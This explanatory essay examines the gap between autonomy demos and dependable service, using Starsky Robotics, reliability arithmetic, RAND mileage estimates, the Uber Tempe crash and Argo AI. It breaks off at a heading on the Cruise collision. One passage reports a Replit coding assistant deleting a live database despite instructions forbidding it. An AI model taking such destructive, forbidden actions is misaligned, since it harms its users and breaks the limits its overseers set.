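# What startup failures and postmortems reveal about the gap between demos and dependable autonomy

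## What separates a demonstration from dependable autonomy?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does a task without a person operating it. Examples include self-driving vehicles, warehouse robots and, more recently, software agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions such as editing a database or placing an order. Engineers have demonstrated such systems since the 1980s. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, told Luckbox (2019) that a car drove itself for ten miles on a freeway in 1987, at over 55 miles per hour. Systems that customers can leave alone have taken much longer, and many companies with convincing demonstrations closed, sold themselves or changed course.

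On 16 June 2019, the San Francisco company Starsky Robotics ran a truck with nobody aboard for 9.4 miles alongside public traffic on the Florida Turnpike. CCJ's *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* (2019) described this as the first such run at highway speed. The company shut down in March 2020, four months after a $20 million funding round fell through (Crowe, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*, 2020).

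Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, told CCJ that the run showed "our truck really works without a person in it". That is fair, but the truck pulled an empty trailer early in the morning, in light traffic and near-perfect weather, with spotter vehicles ahead and behind. The test team had driven the route heavily for two months. A remote driver 200 miles away steered the truck onto the highway and off again. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida* gives the founder's figure for this remote driving as about 0.2 of the 9.4 miles. The run did not show how the truck would handle rain, dense traffic, a loaded trailer or repeated trips. After the company closed, Seltz-Axmacher told Heavy Duty Trucking that Starsky had taken the person out "just for a single test", and that driving the same stretch all day, every day would probably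 have needed another couple of years of work.

### The basic terms

A demonstration, or demo, shows a system doing a task, live or recorded, under conditions its makers chose. Dependable autonomy means doing a task repeatedly in ordinary conditions, without a person watching each run, at a failure rate its users can accept. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines dependability in computing as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". By that definition, users need good reason to trust the system, and one successful run gives them little. The paper also counts a service as failed if the system met its specification but the specification described the job badly.

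A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks its makers intend it to handle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for self-driving vehicles, gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and on prescribed roads. A company can make its technical problem easier by shrinking the domain.

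An edge case is a situation too rare to be well represented in training or testing. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, points out that something common on the street is still an edge case if the training data lack it. His team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training included neither rain nor construction zones. Ordinary things can also combine into an edge case. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. There are so many such cases that their combined risk is significant, even though each one is unlikely.

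Engineers count reliability in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold: 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. According to The Technium, a technology blog, an electricity supply that is 99.9% reliable is out for a whole working day each year, and one that is 99.99% reliable is out for an hour. How many nines a service needs depends on how serious a failure would be. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team got through two or three in five years. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, estimates that it takes ten years or more of steady improvement after a laboratory demo to reach 99.9%, then another ten years for each further nine. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and they differ by a factor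 of four to six on how long each further nine takes, but both men place the demo near the start of the work.

A safety driver monitors the vehicle from inside during testing and is ready to take over. A disengagement occurs when the test driver or the system ends automated driving. In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle or robot that still controls its own movements. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, the assistant can look through the car's cameras and tell it that the object is an empty bag. In teleoperation, a distant person controls the movements directly. SAE International calls this "remote driving" because people use "teleoperation" inconsistently, and does not count it as automation. Starsky's operator teleoperated the truck at both ends of the trip. In between, the operator ordered the lane change, which was closer to remote assistance if the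 truck did its own steering.

A pivot is a change to a different product or market. A postmortem is an account, written after a failure, of what happened and why. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a guide for engineers who run large computer services, a postmortem should also record follow-up actions meant to stop the incident from recurring. A founder who writes one about a closed company has no such actions to assign and no colleagues left to check the account with.

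### The levels of driving automation

Founders of vehicle companies often state their aims as a "level". SAE International defines six levels by how they divide driving between the system and the person.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
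| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and intervenes when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within its operating domain | Takes over when the system asks or plainly fails |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within its domain, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing, while the system is engaged |
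| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a typical driver could drive | Nothing, while the system is engaged |

Manufacturers assign levels of driving automation based on what they designed a feature to do, so the levels don't measure quality. No set of tests can establish the level conclusively, and a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it. Someone who hears "we have a Level 4 truck" therefore learns who is supposed to handle problems, but not how often they occur. A high level also doesn't imply that the driving task is hard, since airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades.

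The press used the automation levels loosely. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Tests Autonomous Truck on Florida Highway* (2019) put the company's technology at Level 4. Ten months later, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020) said the company had been pursuing Level 5, which cannot apply to a truck designed to drive itself only on highways. CCJ reported that lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control were at work on the Turnpike run while the remote operator monitored the truck. The system was at Level 2 if its design relied on that operator to watch the road and step in, but at Level 4 if the truck could have brought itself to a safe stop whenever necessary. Footage of the run would look the same in either case. SAE International similarly advises against the word "unmanned" because an empty cab may have a remote driver.

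### Four differences between a showing and a service

A company can choose the conditions for a demonstration, but a service has to work in whatever conditions its customers and the weather create. Starsky picked a quiet morning for its truck. A robot in a customer's building has to cope with objects that are not quite where it expects them and people who behave unpredictably. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* puts these difficulties at the centre of the field. For software agents, even a small change in wording can cause a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

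Demonstrations also consist of few runs, often one, so they reveal little about how often a system fails. A truck that fails on one trip in ten will get through a single showing nine times out of ten, but if the failures are independent, it will complete a hundred trips in a row only about once in 38,000 tries. Starsky's engineers therefore looked for long series of trips without a disengagement before removing the safety driver. Karpathy told Patel that after a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014, he thought the product was very close. In 2025 he still called self-driving unfinished. For robots, Brooks asks what happens on the 8,354th attempt at the same task, with no engineer standing by. A developer writing for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, built a card-game simulation on a language model and found that only 37% of early runs passed, because one miscounted hand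 spoiled every decision after it.

A demonstration may also depend on human help that viewers don't see. Brooks describes graduate students doing everything they can to get a robot through a laboratory demonstration, and some of the videos that reach the news show teleoperated machines. He does not consider the students' help dishonest, since they want to show that a technique is promising, but he sees a problem when viewers mistake the result for a product. Driverless cars may still rely on hidden help once they are in service. Karpathy suspected that the companies had not so much removed the person as "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he added that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable without remote assistants, except in very constrained settings. The software equivalent would be an employee who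 corrects an agent's work before the customer sees it.

Finally, a maker can leave failures out of a demonstration. Brooks complains that robot videos are released without a count of the takes behind them, and that some run at many times real speed. Once a machine is in service, other people see what it does. Brooks, who encounters driverless cars daily in San Francisco, recounts how some drove into fire scenes they couldn't handle and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. Rabanser and colleagues give a software example, in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They include it among agents that their makers had judged capable in internal assessments.

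### Three questions that people run together

A good demonstration shows only that a system can do a task. Audiences tend to assume it also shows how often the system succeeds and whether anyone can build a business on it.

Rabanser and colleagues note that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. They also show why a success rate alone is an incomplete measure of reliability. Two agents may each fail a tenth of the time, but if one always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn not to give it those tasks, while the other may fail on anything. To measure this consistency, they run each task many times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Using an overall measure that also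 covers robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, they found that two years of model releases up to early 2026 had brought only small gains in reliability, despite much larger gains in capability.

The third question is whether the business can make money, and a company can fail on it even with good answers to the first two. Koopman asks separately whether remote assistants can make robotaxis safe enough and whether a company can operate with few enough assistants to cover its costs. Seltz-Axmacher made a similar point about trucks in his closing post, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. He wrote that even with perfected autonomy and fully validated safety, Starsky would have taken years to deploy enough trucks to make the profits it needed. Starsky was not a pure example, because by Seltz-Axmacher's own estimate the second question was still open.

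The answers also affect one another. Starsky meant to operate its own trucks, and a typical truck moves for only six and a half to eight hours a day. Its founder thought early versions could therefore sit in rest stops for 10 to 15 hours a day, waiting out rain, hail and heavy traffic. That would have raised the success rate by narrowing the operating domain, without making deliveries slower than customers were used to. A robotaxi company can wait out bad weather less easily, because its passengers want to travel when it rains.

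### Kinds of evidence

Founders' accounts are the best source for what a company was trying to do and why it stopped, but founders have reputations and sometimes assets to protect, and their tone can shift with circumstances, as Seltz-Axmacher's did between June 2019 and the spring of 2020. Investigations and court records can draw on documents and testimony that a company would not have volunteered, so they are good evidence about particular events, though not about how common such events are. Operating data, such as miles driven, crashes and calls for help, are the most direct evidence of how often a system works in ordinary conditions, if the company reports failures and human help along with the miles. Controlled tests let an outsider repeat one task many times and change one condition at a time, as Rabanser and colleagues did with reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools,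 but they cover only the problems the testers thought to include.

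## How reliable must a system be to work unattended?

The success rate a system needs to work unattended depends on how much a failure costs, how much it costs to have a person check the work, and how many failures that person would catch. A small calculation shows how much these costs can change the required rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a person does a task for $20. A machine can attempt it for $1 a run, and a reviewer can check the result for $5. The reviewer catches 90% of failures. Each caught failure costs $20, because a person then does the task again, and each missed failure costs $500.

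Let *p* be the machine's success rate. With review, each run costs $6, and a failure adds $20 nine times out of ten and $500 one time in ten, or $68 on average. The expected cost per run is therefore 6 + 68(1 − *p*) dollars with review and 1 + 500(1 − *p*) dollars without it.

Using a machine and reviewing its work becomes cheaper than paying a person to do the task once the machine succeeds about 79% of the time. Letting the machine work unattended is the cheapest option only above about 98.8%. Between roughly 96% and 98.8%, unattended work costs less than paying a person but more than reviewed work.

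If a missed failure costs $50,000, the formulas become 6 + 5,018(1 − *p*) for supervised use and 1 + 50,000(1 − *p*) for unattended use. Supervised use saves money when *p* is above about 99.7%, and unattended use is cheaper still above about 99.99%.

| Success rate | Reviewed, $500 loss | Unattended, $500 loss | Reviewed, $50,000 loss | Unattended, $50,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $19.60 | $101 | $1,010 | $10,001 |
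| 90% | $12.80 | $51 | $508 | $5,001 |
| 99% | $6.68 | $6 | $56 | $501 |
| 99.9% | $6.07 | $1.50 | $11 | $51 |
| 99.99% | $6.01 | $1.05 | $6.50 | $6 |

A machine that is 90% reliable is therefore worth buying at the lower stakes, provided someone checks its work. At the higher stakes, it costs 25 times as much as the person, even with a reviewer.

### What moves the thresholds

Review is worth its cost only while the failure rate, multiplied by the share of failures caught and the money saved by catching one, exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs $5 and catches 90% of failures, and each catch saves $480, the break-even failure rate is 5 ÷ (0.9 × 480), or about 1.2%. If a review cost only $1, supervision would remain worthwhile until the system was about 99.8% reliable. With a $5 review that caught only half the failures, supervised use would be worthwhile only between about 95%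 and 98% reliability, and above that the company might as well drop the review.

The example assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If people got one task in a hundred wrong, including the tasks they redid, supervised use would be worthwhile at success rates above about 74%. The example also uses averages, so it counts a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 as a cost of $5. A small company that could not survive that loss would want a higher success rate than the formula gives.

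The 90% catch rate is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, because people check less when they trust a machine more. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a similar model in which the reviewer chooses how long to look for errors. If an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and missing it loses 600 minutes, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. At higher error rates, a well-informed reviewer spends less time checking as the machine improves, so the work gets faster but the same share of drafts is still wrong after review.

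Reviewers do worse when they trust the machine too much. In Lijo's model, if the machine is wrong often enough to need regular checking, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo also had an AI reviewer check drafts, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts. When given the true rate, it passed no wrong figures. The experiment did not test human reviewers, so for them the effect is still a prediction of the model.

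In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote from their own jobs. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts judged the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's on 47.6% of a 220-task subset. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the paper's own speedup for GPT-5 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model never failed.

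Under the GDPval procedure, a success rate near 50% could save money, while the worked example needed 79%. The figures differ because the GDPval procedure ends when the expert is satisfied and leaves out the cost of failures the expert misses. With a perfect reviewer, the machine in the worked example would pay for itself at a success rate of 30% or higher.

### Errors over many steps

Most useful tasks take many steps. If any error spoils the result and errors are independent, the chance of finishing a 20-step task is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power. A system that gets 95% of steps right finishes 36% of such tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. The system would need to get about 99.94% of steps right to reach the 98.8% that unattended use required in the cheaper example. A system can therefore look far better in a short demonstration than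 it would over a full day's work.

The standard reply is that systems can detect and repair their mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run a program's tests and fix the code when one fails. If a system makes errors on 5% of steps but repairs 90% of them, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps without an unrepaired error rises from 0.36 to 0.90. Teaching a system to check its work may be easier than teaching it to make a tenth as many mistakes.

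Repair works only if the system detects the error and can still undo it. An agent can undo a change to a line of code but not a sent email. If a gap in the system's training caused the error, that gap may also prevent the system from detecting it, in which case having the same system check again won't help.

Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose a system gets 99.9% of steps right on the easy half of its tasks and 90.1% on the hard half. It still averages 95% per step, but it finishes 55% of tasks, because it completes nearly all the easy ones and about one in eight of the hard ones. An owner who could tell them apart in advance would hand over only the easy tasks. The system would still fail 2% of those, so if each failure cost $500, review would still be worth paying for.

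The 20-step formula is therefore best read as a warning about long tasks. A buyer who wants to know how often a system finishes a whole task should measure that directly.

### What it costs to prove a threshold

A company also needs evidence that its system has reached the threshold. If a system fails on a share *q* of runs, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. After *n* runs without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Lijo takes this rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that, at the 0.85% threshold, it would take 352 checked drafts without a fault to justify ending the checks.

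In the worked example, the company needs about 260 clean runs if a missed failure costs $500, and about 27,000 if it costs $50,000. At $5 a check, checking those runs costs $1,300 and $135,000 respectively. If the checks miss a tenth of failures, the company needs about a ninth more runs.

These figures assume a trial with no failures, which a system that just meets the threshold would pass only 5% of the time. A system with half the permitted failure rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74%. The trial can allow for one failure, but it then needs about 4.7/*q* runs instead of about 3/*q*, or 410 instead of 260 in the cheaper case.

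Companies can sometimes make money while collecting this evidence. In the cheaper example, once the system is at least 79% reliable, its work costs less than a person's, even including review, so customers could pay for the whole trial. A company testing a car with a safety driver doesn't get this saving, because it still pays a person for every mile.

### Proving that a car is safe enough

Road deaths are so rare that the same rule requires very long test distances. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the policy research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.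 Kalra and Paddock found that even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

A fleet would have to drive much farther, 8.8 billion miles, to measure a fatality rate of that size to within 20%. A fleet that truly had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was better.

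Today's fleets have changed this calculation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter, or 200 million a year. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000. If mileage grew in proportion, that fleet would drive about a billion miles a year.

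| What the fleet would show about deaths | Miles | 100 test cars | 200 million miles a year | 1 billion miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no worse than 1.09 (no deaths allowed) | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years | 3 months |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years | 9 years |
| It beats human drivers, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 518 years | 57 years | 11 years |

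Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but that target applies only if none of the miles involved a death. Waymo does not report fatalities separately and states on its safety page that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. The target also depends on the human fatality rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the target to about 224 million miles.

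A large improvement takes far less driving to prove than a small one. If a fleet truly had 80% fewer deaths per mile than the 2013 human rate, it would have an 87% chance of having two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles, which would be enough to show that it was better. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the beginning of 2028. This calculation uses the exact probability of each number of deaths, because the bell-curve approximation behind the larger RAND figures is inaccurate when deaths are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE paper, makes that criticism of RAND's estimate and of similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo. The problem has little effect on RAND's 11-billion-mile figure, because its hypothetical fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance.

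Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the required distance at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash. The independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) used only about 50 million miles.

A smaller fleet still has not driven enough miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Tesla said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari could not establish in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* whether these included supervised driving. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate that RAND used.

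A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticized RAND's choice of 100 cars, noting that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a developer could prove safety before selling the cars to the public. Testing with 100,000 cars would expose the public to the risk being measured. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), developers usually introduce a new type of driverless car on a small scale and expand if there are no surprises. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot schemes, simulation, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

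Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few to assess each one. The pooled total gives a fair measure of the service's past effect, but miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

### Does each nine cost the same?

A company whose system is several nines of reliability short of its threshold needs to know how much work each nine will take. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work, which he called the "march of nines". He argued that once a product is in real use, engineers keep finding new behaviours that they have to patch.

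Seltz-Axmacher was more pessimistic. In his March 2020 post on Starsky's closure, which Crowe quotes, he wrote that the industry had expected exponential improvement and was instead seeing "exponential increases in the cost to improve AI systems". As a model improves, he argued, engineers have more trouble finding situations it can't handle, and they need more accurate data to improve it further.

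Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of scale. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every hundred runs, while going from 99% to 99.9% removes fewer than one. If both steps take the same amount of work, as Karpathy holds, then each failure removed in the second step takes ten times as much work as in the first. Measured by success rate, progress would follow an S-curve that flattens near 100%, as Seltz-Axmacher described.

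There is also reason to expect each nine to take more work than the last. A car has to drive about a million miles, on average, to encounter a situation that occurs once in a million miles. If engineers can fix only the problems their cars have encountered, each nine takes about ten times as much driving as the one before. A company could still add nines at a steady pace if its fleet grew tenfold each time or if it generated rare situations in simulation. Karpathy's experience of steady progress at one company is therefore compatible with each nine taking more work.

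An investor's cost of going from one nine of reliability (90%) to five (99.999%) depends heavily on how the cost of each nine grows. If every nine costs the same, the total is four times the cost of the first step, from 90% to 99%. If each nine costs twice as much as the last, the total is 15 times the cost of the first step, and if each costs ten times as much, it is 1,111 times.

To decide between the two claims, one would need a single system's failure rate across at least three nines, measured with the same definition of failure and in the same operating domain throughout, and a record of what its maker had spent. On a chart of nines against total spending, Karpathy's rule would give a straight line, while Seltz-Axmacher's claim, if it is about nines at all, would give a curve that flattened out.

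Neither man offers such data. Karpathy's count of Tesla's nines was a rough guess, and he did not define a failure, which makes a large difference to the count. Patel's figure of one human driving mistake every 400,000 miles is between five and six nines per mile, while the human record on deaths is almost eight nines. Waymo's public figures cover miles and crashes but not spending, and the company added cities over the same period. The published evidence therefore can't settle the question.

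Seltz-Axmacher's forecast has held up less well than his claim about cost. He thought Level 3, at which a person must be ready to take over, was the most likely limit of human-equivalent driving. Waymo has gone past that limit, though Karpathy still described its service as uneconomical in 2025.

People also disagree about whether software agents face the same march toward reliability as self-driving cars. Patel suggested that language models already supply much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build from scratch, so giving an agent a new kind of work might be more like moving a working car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still had many gaps, but he accepted that software can spread much faster than anything physical. Software can also reach its failures sooner, since, as Patel observed, an agent that writes code all day would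 get through the equivalent of a human driver's seven years between mistakes in far less time.

### Which human should a machine match?

The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, with some overlap. Leaving out the alcohol-related crashes would lower the rate to roughly 0.64 and raise the failure-free distance from 275 million miles to about 470 million. The true rate for sober drivers would be slightly higher than 0.64, because this calculation still includes the miles that drunk people drove, and nobody knows how many there were.

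Waymo doesn't publish a comparison with unimpaired drivers, partly because this mileage is missing. It compares its cars with the average driver in the cities where it operates, because it wants to measure how they affect current road safety. When it tests how well its software avoids collisions, it still uses a stricter standard, a model of a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. It advises against comparing its cars with the national average, since crash rates differ greatly from place to place. A comparison with taxi drivers would also be useful, but Waymo knows of no public data for one.

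Any human baseline can also change. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mainly because of better vehicle design. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with no improvement.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A city that wants fewer deaths should compare the machine with whoever would otherwise have driven those miles. A sober passenger choosing between a robotaxi and their own car should compare it with a sober driver. An employer should compare it with its own staff, who may be well above average. Patwardhan and colleagues took this approach for office work, measuring models against professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

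People also go on dying in ordinary crashes while a developer works towards a stricter standard. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than the average driver would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo benefits from that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound where the cars replace average driving. If robotaxis mainly replaced sober taxi drivers, a car only slightly safer than the average driver could increase deaths.

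## Why did self-driving companies with working vehicles close?

Starsky Robotics, Uber's self-driving unit, Argo AI and Cruise all had vehicles that drove themselves on public roads. By the end of 2024, each had closed, changed hands or lost its owner's funding. Starsky raised about $21 million in total, while Cruise spent more than $10 billion, so a shortage of money cannot explain both outcomes in the same way.

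### Starsky Robotics

Seltz-Axmacher started Starsky Robotics in 2015 to build driverless trucks, as he recounts in *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020). He planned to automate only part of each journey and leave the rest to remote drivers. The remote driver who steered at both ends of the Florida run could also take a truck through local streets to a distribution centre, so the software did not have to handle most junctions and pedestrians. Since a long haul is mostly highway, one remote driver could in principle have served several trucks.

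Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020) quotes the founder's list of milestones. In 2016 a customer paid Starsky for work done by a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel. In 2018 a Starsky truck ran unmanned on a closed road, and in 2019 the company made the Florida run. Starsky did this with only 30 engineers.

After the $20 million funding round collapsed, Starsky furloughed most of its staff and looked for a buyer. Seltz-Axmacher was still trying to sell its patents when he announced the closure. Crowe reports that he mainly blamed timing. Supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, had improved so fast around 2015 that investors expected driverless cars within a few years. When the breakthroughs didn't come, investors left the whole field, including Starsky, whose design depended on those breakthroughs less than most. Trucking had also been in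 recession for about 18 months, and investors disliked Starsky's plan to operate the trucks itself.

Seltz-Axmacher also complained that investors gave him no credit for safety work. According to a third-hand account in Big Education Ape's blog post *AI Is Not Going To Drive Trucks (Or Your Classroom)* (2020), he told Automotive News that venture capitalists had trouble seeing why Starsky spent so heavily on validating its system and preparing a backup before the first unmanned run. The complaint is plausible, because someone watching the Florida run could not have seen that work.

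The investors may have had a sounder reason, though. Starsky had raised $16.5 million in March 2018 and was short of money about 20 months later. If it had spent nearly all of that, another $20 million would have lasted about two years at the same rate. Seltz-Axmacher thought he needed roughly that long to run one stretch of highway every day, which would have left no money for a fleet. No outside body measured how often the truck needed help, so the public record can't show whether his estimate was realistic.

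### Uber and the Tempe crash

Uber had far more money and practice. By March 2018, its Advanced Technologies Group employed over 1,000 people and tested cars in five locations. Its fleet had driven one 11.2-mile route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber car. These figures come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

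On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars, a modified Volvo with a safety driver aboard, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. At 44 mph, the car needed roughly 90 feet to stop under the hardest braking Uber allowed its software, not counting the time the brakes take to build up. But for more than four seconds, the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of movement from which to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary, generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lanes, and was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

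The software did not place the pedestrian squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 75 feet away, too close to stop within the braking limit. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because they worried that false alarms would make the cars brake hard unnecessarily. No alert sounded when the pause began. By the time it ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded a warning and began slowing gently 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

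Volvo had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but the margin is large.

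Uber was relying on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Managers rarely checked the in-car video, though their checks in the 11 months to February 2018 caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone policy. Lijo's model predicts the same kind of lapse in people who check office work.

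The 50,000 trips had therefore tested the software together with a safety driver. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so the software had a blind spot for a common event, and attentive drivers had presumably been compensating for it. Even if every trip was a full loop, the total was 560,000 miles, about 0.2% of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's test requires.

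Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The company ordered internal and external reviews and accepted many of their criticisms. It removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's braking switched on and put two people back in each car. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. Testing resumed in December 2018, but 11 months later it was still confined to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020, with the pandemic cutting into its ride business, Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora in return for a stake. The crash kept Uber's engineers from doing much of the road testing they would otherwise have done, but it did not close the unit by itself, since Uber kept it going for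 almost three more years.

### Argo AI

Argo AI closed without a comparable disaster. Ford put $1 billion into the company in 2017, and Volkswagen invested later. In May 2022 Argo began carrying its own employees in driverless cars in Miami and Austin, but its owners shut it down five months later.

In a statement quoted by Just Auto, Ford said that in 2017 it had expected to bring Level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021. Jim Farley, its chief executive, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford would instead spend the money on Level 2 and 3 driver assistance. On the results call, quoted by Covering Companies, Farley said that the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion or more and that nobody had yet found a profitable business model at scale.

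Farley's argument rested on the words "profitable" and "at scale". Driverless cars already worked well enough for Cruise to sell rides in them in San Francisco. But Ford would gain little by paying to be early if another company was going to perfect the technology and sell it, and Ford could sell better driver assistance within a few years. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo, which pushed it into a loss for the quarter.

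Volkswagen said it would concentrate on other partnerships, including one with the supplier Bosch. Fortune (2022), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Ford's decision had led Volkswagen to withdraw. Neither owner published data on how often Argo's cars needed help, so outsiders can't tell how close the company was to a dependable service. Its closure shows that two large carmakers thought the remaining work would cost too much.

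### The Cruise collision, step by step

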